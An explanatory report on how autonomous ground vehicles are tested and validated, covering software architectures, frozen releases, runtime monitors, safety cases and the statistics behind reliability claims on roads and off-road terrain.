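# Validation testing and the reliability of autonomous ground vehicles, on roads and in unstructured terrain

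## The vehicles, the tests and the measures of reliability

An autonomous ground vehicle is a car, truck, cart or work machine whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without human supervision. The best-known examples are the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. They had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Other machines deliver mail around a university campus, dig on construction sites or cross open country. During testing, a safety driver usually sits at the controls, ready to take over.

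Trust in autonomous ground vehicles rests mainly on driving them for a long time in many places and counting what goes wrong. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job over a stated distance or time in stated conditions. A count of failures therefore means little without knowing which software version was running, where the vehicle drove, and what the testers counted as a failure.

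### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. The first consists of sensors, which include cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), counters on the wheels, motion sensors and a satellite receiver. Localisation combines their readings with a stored map to estimate where the vehicle is and which way it points. Perception finds and classifies objects, marks the drivable area and estimates how fast everything else is moving. Prediction forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Planning then picks a trajectory, which is a path with speeds attached, and control turns it into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Errors in one module affect those after it, so if perception misses a cyclist, planning can produce a smooth, comfortable path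 straight through the cyclist's position.

Any of these modules may contain a learned component, usually a neural network. Older software followed rules written by a programmer, whereas a learned component's behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training on examples. The interfaces between modules can also cause problems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that a perception module may score well on detection measures that hardly matter to the planner, and that a prediction module may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Engineers responded with end-to-end driving, in which they train the stages jointly so that an error in the final driving command adjusts weights all the way back to the camera input. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that Tesla did this in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines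 of hand-written code with a single network.

Waymo's design lies in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two learned encoders, one that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and one that uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle in the road. A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, produces maps and generates trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectories. That layer is a runtime monitor, a simpler subsystem that checks the main software during driving and can slow or stop the vehicle. Waymo's monitor is simple only relative to the main software. Waymo calls it AI-based and builds it partly with reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, so a tester has to allow for faults in the monitor as well.

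### What it means to freeze a release

Most of this software does not learn while it drives. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, by Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), describes the usual practice in machine learning, in which developers train a network on one set of data, check it on another set held back from training, save it, and stop changing the weights. The equivalent for a vehicle is a frozen release, a version of the software, including its learned parts, that does not change while people test or use it. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), all at Waymo, the company's approval is narrower still and covers one configuration of hardware and software, on one vehicle platform, for one use. However, Waymo updates its maps continuously, so two drives on the same release may start from different maps.

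The alternative is continual learning, in which the weights keep changing in service. The same choice arises in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays static in operation, from "learning" AI, which adapts, and calls for different assurance methods for each.

A network whose weights are frozen after training cannot adapt when conditions change. Goodman and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. It classified every image correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% of them at 90 to 120. Retraining on the incoming images improved accuracy when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed fast. This was a toy problem with 80 training images, but a vehicle faces the same kind of difficulty when it leaves the conditions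 its training covered.

Developers accept this drawback because a system that changes in service can get worse after it has passed its tests. A network that learns new material may lose what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The FAA gives a similar warning, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, that adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety profile. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) found that methods for updating models in service were scarce and typically could not give the assurance that safety-critical uses need. Record-keeping is another reason, since test results describe the software version that produced them, and the 2026 rules of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, *Order to Adopt*, require companies to name the version in each test vehicle.

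### Measuring a failure rate and lowering it

Driving a frozen release for more miles improves the estimate of its failure rate but does not change the rate itself. Suppose a release fails once every 1,000 miles on average. After 10,000 miles, its testers will have seen about ten failures, and their estimate of the rate could easily be off by a third. After 100,000 miles, they will have seen about a hundred, and the likely error falls to a tenth of the rate.

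Driving reveals faults, but the rate falls when someone repairs them and releases a new version. According to Waymo's 2025 account, an automated critic flags poor driving in the logs. The company then generates better alternatives to what the vehicle did, retrains on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version only after a safety review.

Reliability growth, a fall in failure rate across successive releases, is not guaranteed. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of the car industry's functional-safety standard, notes that training may produce a different network even from the same data. A release retrained to fix a fault may therefore lose something that used to work. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's reviewers check for such losses by comparing each candidate release's predicted collision performance with that of earlier releases.

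Verification checks, by formal proof, analysis or test, that a system meets its written specification. At Waymo, each requirement has measurable items that the system must pass. Validation testing runs the whole vehicle in its intended conditions, or in a model of them, to see whether it does what its users need. For example, a vehicle required to stop for any obstacle taller than 30 centimetres could pass every item and still stop at the edge of a meadow, because the people who wrote the requirement did not consider grass. A safety case, which is a structured written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, draws on evidence from both verification and validation.

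The operational design domain is the range of places, speeds, weather and types of road or ground in which the developer intends the vehicle to work. The California DMV also includes time of day, and requires companies to test in controlled conditions that resemble each domain before they go onto public roads. Two places within the same domain can still differ. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities that both fall within the permitted range of rainfall, though one is much wetter.

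### A marked street and a field of tall grass

Road engineers have already solved much of the driving problem on a marked city street. Paint shows where the lanes run, signals control right of way, the surface will bear the vehicle's weight, and a detailed map can record all of this in advance. Waymo treats its maps as a prior, a starting expectation to be compared with sensor readings, which frees computing power for whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

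Unstructured terrain is ground without lanes, signs, prepared surfaces or reliable maps, such as a field of tall grass. Laser pulses bounce off the grass much as they would off something solid, and the grass may hide firm soil, a ditch or a boulder. The software has to estimate traversability, meaning whether this vehicle can cross this patch of ground, on the spot. *UnsDrive* (2026) describes the task as reasoning about free space, traversability and terrain shape when cues from lanes, the meaning of objects and geometry are all weak.

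Training data is also scarcer for unstructured terrain. *TNS* (2021), a paper on self-driving excavators, noted that perception software scores highly on large urban datasets, but that fewer datasets cover trails, forests, creeks and building sites.

Many driving environments are less structured than ordinary roads but more structured than open terrain. Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, ran a self-driving mail cart on the campus of UC San Diego. They divided its routes into regular roads, with defined lanes and right-of-way rules, and "dynamic" roads, such as alleys and walkways, where there were no lanes and the cart mixed with other traffic. Dynamic roads made up 22% of one route and 58% of the other.

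### Rates, times and distances

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per mile, kilometre, hour or scenario, for a stated kind of failure in stated conditions. Mean time between failures is operating time divided by the number of failures, and is the reciprocal of the failure rate when that rate is constant. For vehicles, it is often more convenient to use the mean distance between interventions, which is the distance driven autonomously divided by the number of interventions. An intervention is any occasion when a person must take over, rescue or redirect the vehicle.

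The mail cart gives a worked case. It drove 89.9 kilometres by itself, over 6.9 hours, and Paz and colleagues report a mean distance between interventions of 380.4 metres. The number of interventions and their rate follow:

89,900 m ÷ 380.4 m ≈ 236 interventions

236 ÷ 89.9 km ≈ 2.6 interventions per kilometre

If interventions occurred at random and at a steady rate, with a mean of 380 metres between them, only about 37% of 380-metre stretches would pass without one.

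The rate also varied by season. The cart averaged 414 metres between interventions in summer and 283 in autumn, a 46% higher rate of intervention on the same two routes. Paz and colleagues attribute the difference to traffic, since students were moving in and starting classes. The summer, autumn and overall averages imply that about four-fifths of the distance was driven in summer. If the cart had driven equally far in each season, at the same seasonal rates, the overall average would have been about 336 metres, with no change in the cart itself. Any single average has this weakness, and robot engineers have long been aware of it. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* (Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollennu, 2005) extended mean time to failure so that the rate depends on operating conditions.

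The formula also gives an infinite mean distance when there are no interventions, whether the vehicle has driven one kilometre or a million. Deciding how much confidence to place in a clean record of a given length requires statistics.

### Crashes, disengagements and stuck vehicles

Crashes, disengagements and stuck vehicles all count as failures, but different people record them under different rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on publicly accessible roads, so its count doesn't include a vehicle that rolls over in a field.

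In the reports companies long filed with California, a disengagement was any switch from the automated system to the safety driver, even one made by a nervous driver as a precaution. The state dropped this measure in 2026 because, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. The replacement counts only the occasions when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation keeps the system from driving reliably. The new count should be smaller and more relevant, but it depends more on judgement because someone has to decide why the driver took over.

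The *Order to Adopt* defines a "vehicle immobilization" as a driverless vehicle stopping in an active travel lane of a public road and needing either retrieval or a human driver, on the scene or remote, to move it. Favarò and colleagues similarly distinguish a stop, which is temporary and recoverable, from a stranding, which ends with someone retrieving the vehicle.

These definitions make direct comparison impossible. A disengagement can occur only with a safety driver on board and an immobilisation only in a driverless vehicle, so no mile of driving can produce both. Crashes and disengagements can't be compared directly because, when a safety driver takes over, nobody can tell from the log alone whether the driver prevented a crash or interrupted a manoeuvre that would have ended safely.

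Software that stops the vehicle at every doubtful reading will tend to have fewer collisions but strand its passengers more often, and a developer that published only the crash rate would make this caution look like an improvement. Waymo judges the two separately. Its reviewers compare predicted collisions per million miles, grouped by severity, with a benchmark from human drivers. They hold improper stops, slowdowns and strandings to separate target rates, which include a bounded estimate of how much these events add to collisions.

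### The two claims

One claim in the debate about testing is that reliability follows the volume of testing. Waymo holds that nothing replaces fully autonomous miles, and that a system matures only when it has sole charge of the driving. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) ties permits to distance, requiring 50,000 test miles per phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a safety case. But driving more miles on an unchanged software release only improves the estimate of its failure rate, and lowering that rate takes repairs. Where a company's mileage and reliability rise together, testing may have led to repairs that made the vehicles more reliable, or the company may have driven more because its vehicles were already reliable.

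The other claim is that reliability falls in unstructured terrain. *Learning Off-Road Terrain Traversability with Self-Supervisions Only* (2023) warns that methods that rely heavily on their training data misjudge ground unlike anything in it, and that a vehicle off-road has a considerable chance of meeting such ground. This is a reason to expect a drop in reliability, based on how the software works, but it doesn't show how large the drop is. Measuring it requires changing only the ground while keeping the software release and the definition of failure the same.

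## Why assurance rests on testing rather than proof

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the skyscraper as an example of confidence that comes from analysis. Engineers calculate from the forces they expect and the strength of the structure, because each building is a new design, gentle tests reveal little, and nobody loads a skyscraper until it falls. Some researchers have tried to gain the same kind of confidence in vehicles, but they have had trouble, mainly with perception.

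### The missing specification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check a system. A road test samples a few of the situations a vehicle might meet, whereas a proof covers every state in the mathematical model of the system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government testers, lists the main techniques. In model checking, software searches every state of a finite model. In theorem proving, engineers show by logical steps that the design has the property they want.

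Writing a specification and proving that software meets it both take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of hand-written proof and 25 to 30 person-years. Better automated provers should reduce that work, but they cannot make up for a missing specification.

Engineers can write a complete specification for many parts of a vehicle. For example, if the brakes must reach a given pressure within a tenth of a second of the command, that requirement determines whether any brake responded correctly to any command. A requirement to "recognise every obstacle" is not precise enough to determine whether a perception system's output is correct. The input to perception is a grid of pixel values or a cloud of laser returns, and a complete specification would have to state, for every possible grid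 or cloud, whether it contains an obstacle. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers use machine learning for perception because they have no concise statement of how the output should depend on the input. If developers could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, they could program that definition directly instead of training a model.

Each attempt to define an obstacle in everyday words raises a new problem. A rule to stop for objects above a certain height makes the vehicle stop for meadow grass. A rule to stop for solid objects depends on a property that a camera does not measure. A rule to stop for anything that could damage the vehicle depends on the vehicle, its speed and whatever is hidden in the grass.

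*Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) lists learning from examples among five problems that make autonomous vehicles hard to test. The accompanying slides describe the training data as the de facto requirements. Nobody knows whether those requirements are complete, and a moderately rare case missing from them may produce unexpected behaviour. People are also poor judges of which cases a network will treat as similar. The slides show pairs of pictures that look the same to a person, but a network recognised a bus in only one of each pair.

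Researchers can prove narrower properties of a network, for instance that small changes in brightness will not alter the label it gives a particular image. Jackson and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had shown such techniques working at industrial scale, and that it was unclear which properties of a perception system were worth proving.

Testing, like proof, needs a standard of correctness. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a review of 247 papers on testing robots, includes the expected outcome in its definition of a test case and notes that expected behaviour is hard to specify when the environment varies widely. But a tester has to judge only the drive they are observing. Someone who sees a vehicle stop at the edge of a meadow can tell that it has made a mistake, even if they can't give a general definition of an obstacle.

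### A formal model of safe driving

Proof is more promising for the decisions that come after perception. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. They concede that no car can guarantee that it will avoid every crash, since a car surrounded by traffic cannot escape if a neighbour swerves into it. They aim instead for a car that never causes a crash and leaves enough margin for the reasonable mistakes of others.

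The model turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want the rules to match how people interpret the law and to prevent all crashes if every road user obeys them. They also want the rules to allow fairly brisk driving, because an overcautious car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Finally, engineers must be able to prove that a car follows the rules without tracing every remote consequence of each manoeuvre.

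A simplified rule for following distance illustrates this kind of proof. Suppose that two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The one in front can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared. The one behind takes a second to respond and can then brake at 4 or better. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so before they stop the cars travel:

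front car: 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 m

rear car: (20 × 1) + 20² ÷ (2 × 4) = 70 m

A gap of 45 metres is therefore enough for any two cars that fit the description. This follows from the laws of motion, so it needs no road test.

A proof that a driving rule prevents collisions holds only if the real situation matches the proof's assumptions. If perception places the front car 50 metres away when it is really 35, the planner can follow the rule and the cars may still collide. If the rear car is on wet grass and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of 95 metres, and the software must first detect the wet grass. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values of such parameters to discussion with regulators. That is workable on paved roads, where grip varies within limits that engineers know fairly well, but much harder where the surface changes every few metres.

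For perception, they propose checking sensing against large labelled datasets and using at least two independent subsystems capable of detecting any object. If each subsystem misses a dangerous object once in 30,000 hours, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss in the same hour only about once in 900 million hours. This calculation makes it plausible that, as they claim, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could support a target of one fatality per billion hours. But it doesn't hold if the misses are related, and tall grass can hide a boulder from a camera and a laser scanner at once. Jackson and colleagues also caution that a second, different implementation adds less confidence than people often assume.

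Even the formal model needs test data, though for perception rather than for the whole car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object strongly to counting miles. By their estimate, a company would have to drive some 30 billion miles to support that same target, and would have to drive them again after changing one line of planning code, because the change might cause a new failure. A company can also accumulate easy miles on empty roads. Disengagements are more frequent than crashes and so give more data, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that near-accidents predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

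This is a good objection to using mileage to prove that deaths will be extremely rare, but it is much weaker when mileage is used to measure common failures. For example, less than seven hours of driving was enough to produce a usable estimate of the San Diego mail cart's intervention rate.

### Monitors that check the software as it drives

Another approach is to add a runtime monitor that engineers can prove correct, even though they cannot prove the main software correct. The classic version, the Simplex architecture, runs a high-performance controller, which may contain neural networks, alongside a simple, carefully verified one. Engineers work out the set of states from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe, and that controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of the set. The Boeing 777 uses a similar scheme, with a secondary controller based on the control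 laws of the older 747.

Cars are a harder case because both controllers rely on the same perception software, so if it misses a pedestrian, both controllers do too. Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own simplified perception system but decided that this would not work. They wanted the monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervening only when there was danger) and sensitive (catching dangers across the usual range of conditions). These aims conflict in snow. A monitor that brakes for a few nearby laser returns will brake for snowflakes on an empty road, while one that ignores them may ignore a motorcycle. Telling snowflakes from a motorcycle takes complicated software, which is hard to verify.

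The proposed solution, Certified Control, has the main software do the hard work and the monitor only check the result, which is easier, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. In the version for laser scanners, the main software proposes an action, such as continuing ahead. It discards the laser readings it classifies as snow and puts the rest into a certificate, along with the edges of the lane, the stopping distance and the largest permitted gap between points. The sensor signs its readings, so the main software can leave readings out but cannot add false ones.

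The monitor then checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points spread across the whole cross-section of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds the limit. If a check fails, the monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

The checks work because each laser return is evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the point it hit. When enough clear lines fill the lane, nothing both wider and taller than the gaps between them can be within the stopping distance. Jackson and colleagues confirmed this reasoning with an automated solver for up to 100 points, and proved by hand that the monitor's code makes the checks correctly. The monitor took 32 lines of code, while the controller and its libraries took 2,162, even though the controller did only basic snow filtering and used no machine learning.

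In a test on a one-tenth-scale model car, with falling confetti standing in for snow, the monitor accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. The controller was then altered so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. The missing readings left gaps in the certificate, and the monitor rejected it.

The proof covers only a narrow property. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and a thin pole or a slanting object could go undetected between the points. The scheme also assumes that the sensors and brakes work and that the main software can produce evidence for its choices. The last assumption may not hold for a single network that turns camera images into steering commands.

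The certificate would be less reliable off-road. Grass produces genuine laser returns at close range, and discarding them would leave gaps, so the monitor would stop the vehicle at a meadow. A ditch does not block laser beams, so the certificate could pass even with a ditch straight ahead.

Monitors work best where the danger can be measured without perception. Koopman and Wagner report success with a monitor that shut down the APD, an unmanned military vehicle, when it went too fast. They assign all the safety requirements to the monitor, so that a fault in the learned software stops the vehicle instead of making it do something dangerous, which they call a drivability problem. On a street, a backup system needs only a few seconds to pull over or stop in lane, but in open country the same stop may strand the vehicle and count as an intervention.

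Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, describe a monitor meant to protect the mission as well as the vehicle. It checks for commands that are safe for now but would make the mission fail by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a forbidden zone or using up the fuel budget. It predicts several steps ahead, and if the prediction breaks a safety or mission limit, it replaces the command with cautious lane-following at lower speed. Tsai and Hariri injected faulty commands into a highway simulator and ran each method 108 times. About 44% of missions succeeded without a monitor. A Simplex-style safety monitor did not improve this rate, because it detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised it to 73%. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, with a learned controller issuing the commands, success rose from 28% to 75%.

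Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 runs that still failed, and in all 30 the fallback had activated but had not been enough. Twenty-four involved a breach of the basic driving-safety limits, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Tsai and Hariri blame weak recovery more than weak detection. That is fair for most of the runs, but in nine of them the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all. Looking four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72%, though the four-step version also rejected 8% of feasible commands in runs with no faults. In all these tests, the researchers corrupted only the commands and left perception intact. They found the 30 failures by running the system, so the monitor itself also needed testing.

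### Learning while driving

A vehicle running a frozen software release cannot learn from what it encounters on the road, so an obvious remedy is to let it learn in service. After driving through one patch of tall grass unharmed, it could treat the next as passable without waiting for a new release. The Department of Defense calls this dynamic learning and considers it not yet widespread. The department sees it as a significant advantage over static systems on a battlefield, where an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour.

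The Department also gives an example of how adaptation could go wrong. A vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. This keeps it off branches, but it may now also avoid dirt tracks, ploughed fields and dead grass. The change may be barely perceptible, and testers would have to discover it before they could judge whether it was appropriate.

Learning also weakens the evidence testers already have, because their results describe software that has since changed. Suppose 100 vehicles each drive 1,000 kilometres on the same frozen release. Their testers have 100,000 kilometres of evidence about one system. If each vehicle learns separately, the testers have at most 1,000 kilometres of evidence about each of 100 different systems, all of which were changing throughout. Forgetting makes this worse. The Department warns that a learning component may lose its training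 for rare but important situations when everyday use does not include them. Failures in those situations are likely to do the most harm.

Testers could try to validate the learning process instead of its latest result. They would then have to show that the vehicle adapts well after any plausible run of experiences, which is a larger task than testing one release. Limits set by a monitor would help, provided the learning process could not alter the monitor. Retraining between frozen releases, as Waymo does, keeps much of the benefit of learning, but improvements arrive more slowly and someone still has to test each repair.

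### The case against test, fail, patch and test again

Koopman and Wagner complain that software testing is too often "simply a bug hunt". They argue that running the whole vehicle, patching whatever fails and running it again will not make autonomous vehicles safe enough to deploy at scale. They compare this cycle with the V model in ISO 26262, in which engineers work down one side of the V from requirements to design to code, then up the other side, testing each level against the matching document. Learned software has training data in place of those documents, so it cannot be tested against them in this way.

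Randomness makes it harder to tell whether a patch has worked. Some path planners generate candidate routes at random and pick the best, and small differences at the start of a run can lead to quite different drives. If a fault shows up in one run out of five, a tester who changes nothing and repeats the run once has an 80% chance of seeing it pass. Ten repeats would all pass by luck about 11% of the time.

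A vehicle can also pass a test for the wrong reason. It might stop for a log on the test track because it has learned to react to the cones around the log. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) recommends designing the software so that testers can observe its intermediate results and check the reason as well as the outcome. It also recommends combining a driving test with monitoring throughout the vehicle's life, and keeping an explicit record of what remains uncertain.

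Koopman and Wagner's other remedies include releasing vehicles in phases, with the operating conditions relaxed a little each time, and fault injection, in which testers deliberately feed corrupted data into the software. They report that a stress-testing project at a robotics centre found systems that failed when a calculation returned something that was not a number, when the clock jumped backwards, or when old sensor data arrived as if it were new. They write that this method commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed. The claim is believable, because a vehicle could drive for years before its clock jumped backwards, but they give no counts, so it is hard to know how much the method adds.

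Fault injection and phased release are both kinds of testing. Koopman and Wagner argue against relying on distance driven and patches alone. They propose better-chosen tests and a monitor simple enough for established safety methods.

### What the Defense Department asks of testers

The Department's September 2025 guidebook is advisory and covers only military systems. Its central point is that no single method can supply enough evidence about an autonomous system, so testers should combine several in one argument.

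One recommended approach starts with individual components, such as a target detector and its camera. Testers run these through large batches of cheap simulated trials to find where performance begins to break down. They then spend their costly field tests near that boundary, because they learn little from a test that the system is sure to pass or fail. If the field results disagree with the simulation, they correct the simulation and run the batch again. They go on to test groups of components and finally the whole vehicle, where parts that worked separately may interact in unforeseen ways.

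Testers have to be selective because there are so many possible situations, billions to trillions by the Department's estimate. Ten factors, such as rain, light, slope and surface hardness, with ten levels each, make ten billion combinations, which would take about 19,000 years to test at one minute each. Repeating a test under the same conditions shows how much the vehicle varies from run to run but reveals little about how it would perform under other conditions, so the Department wants testers to use statistical design to spread their trials across the range. It acknowledges that methods fast enough to cover many situations rely on simplifying assumptions, while the most realistic tests can cover only a few.

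The Department also says testing should continue after the military accepts the vehicle, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. Users may also use a vehicle for more than its original purpose. One of the guidebook's examples is a ground vehicle designed for fully marked US roads that later has to drive on unmarked ones.

To track progress, the Department suggests plotting major failures, losses of control and wrong decisions over time, as engineers do for reliability growth. It warns that most growth models don't account for changes in the environment. This matters a good deal for off-road vehicles, because a team that moved its trials from a rocky slope to a dry field could record fewer failures without having fixed anything.

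Under the guidebook, the Department gives more credit to runtime monitors, accepting weaker evidence about the rest of the software when a vehicle has a validated one. This is reasonable for hazards that the monitor can detect and the fallback can handle, but Tsai and Hariri's 30 failures show that a run can still fail after the fallback activates. Validation must therefore include tests of the fallback's recovery as well as the monitor's alarm.

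### Testing inside a safety case

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), is UL's standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It calls for developers to provide a safety case. The third edition added autonomous trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). It was still the latest edition on sale in mid-2026.

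UL's *Intent and key principles* explains that UL also intends the standard for mining and farm vehicles. However, the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), gave developers extensive lists of points to consider for light road vehicles and did not specifically attempt to do the same for other uses. GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) reproduces the current scope, which describes the requirements as necessary "but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and calls for design teams to add items that suit their own vehicle and operational design domain.

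Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, explain that the claim "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for any evidence to support directly. The developer therefore divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it, such as thin test coverage.

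For a cart that delivers parcels on a campus, a proof could support the claim that the planner keeps a safe distance from every pedestrian the cart has detected. A small monitor, with a test of the brakes, could support the claim that the cart never exceeds walking pace. The claim that perception detects nearly all pedestrians has to rest on trials, and a reviewer could challenge it if the trials all took place in summer. The developer must also argue that these claims together show that the cart is safe, with no hazard omitted. Analysis can make that argument more plausible, but driving the complete cart around the campus is the most direct check because it exposes the cart to hazards that nobody anticipated.

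Testing can fairly be called the main source of confidence in the whole vehicle, although proofs and monitors reduce what the tests have to show. Capping the cart's speed, for example, leaves it fewer ways to hurt anyone, so its testers can concentrate on what it fails to detect. Testing provides less confidence about very rare and very serious failures, because no practical amount of driving would reveal them. For those, the developer has to rely on a safety case, a reasoned argument that the vehicle is safe, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a case lacks the scientific basis of statistical testing.

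Researchers have not followed the same priorities. Chur and colleagues reviewed 247 papers and classed 43 as mainly about simulation, 13 as about real-world testing and only four as about testing a robot from end to end.

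## How much failure-free driving supports a reliability claim

A vehicle may finish a test without failing because it is reliable or because it was lucky. Luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the test gets longer. If the software release and the driving conditions stay the same, a short calculation shows how quickly this happens.

### The arithmetic of a clean record

Let p be the probability that the vehicle fails in any one mile, so that it gets through the mile with probability 1 − p. If what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next, the chance of n clean miles in a row is:

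chance of n clean miles = (1 − p)^n

A vehicle that fails once every 1,000 miles on average has a failure probability of p = 0.001 per mile. It has a 90% chance of completing 100 miles without failing, a 37% chance of completing 1,000 and a 5% chance of completing 3,000. So driving 100 miles without failing is almost no evidence against a failure rate of one per 1,000 miles, but driving 3,000 is fairly strong evidence.

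Testers usually work backwards. They choose the worst failure rate they would accept, then find the distance that a vehicle with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing cleanly. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Supporting a claimed mean distance between failures at 95% confidence therefore requires driving about three times that distance without a failure. The multiple is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.7 at 50%.

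Suppose an off-road team wants to claim that its vehicle averages at least 100 kilometres between interventions on a certain kind of ground. The highest acceptable rate is 0.01 interventions per kilometre, so the team needs to drive about 300 kilometres without an intervention.

That is a hard test to pass, even for a vehicle that deserves to. One that really averages 200 kilometres between interventions has only a 22% chance of a clean 300, and one that averages 1,000 kilometres still fails about a quarter of the time. The team can make the test fairer by driving further and allowing a few interventions. The chance of at most k failures in n miles is the sum, for every i from 0 to k, of:

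C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n miles contain a failure. Setting the sum to 5% gives the distances for the 100-kilometre claim:

| Interventions allowed | Distance needed | Chance that a vehicle averaging 500 km passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 km | 55% |
| 1 | 470 km | 75% |
| 2 | 630 km | 87% |
| 5 | 1,050 km | 98% |

The team must choose a row before the test starts. Suppose it plans to drive 300 kilometres without an intervention, but has one and extends the test to 470, then has another and extends it to 630. A vehicle that averages exactly 100 kilometres between interventions would pass at one of those three points about 9% of the time, so the team could no longer claim 95% confidence.

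### RAND's figures for road deaths

The best-known use of this calculation is a 2016 study for RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took American drivers as their benchmark. In 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an autonomous fleet is no worse, the clean distance is:

2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

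A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. This is a lower bound, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distance needed to estimate a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers really is safer:

| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
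|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 8.8 billion miles figure reflects chance variation in failure counts. At 95% confidence, a count of x failures has a relative margin of error of about 1.96 ÷ √x. A 20% margin therefore requires 96 failures, and at the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles.

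To show that an autonomous fleet is safer than human drivers, testers have to distinguish two similar death rates. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a fleet that is 20% safer would cause about 43. The fleet's count would typically vary by six or seven either way, so a gap of 11 is just large enough to be significant. But the fleet has about an even chance of doing worse than its average, and then the test would fail to show that it is safer. Raising the chance of showing the improvement from 50% to 80% requires 11 billion miles.

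Both numbers are cited as RAND's answer. For example, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites 5 billion. The journal version of the study, *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016, revised July 2016), gives both and explains the difference. For a 5% improvement, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that RAND's model relies on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula, and it hardly affects the 5 billion, since an exact calculation for 43 deaths gives about 5.1 billion. The objection matters more for a fleet that has had between one and ten fatal crashes, and the paper proposes a method for that range.

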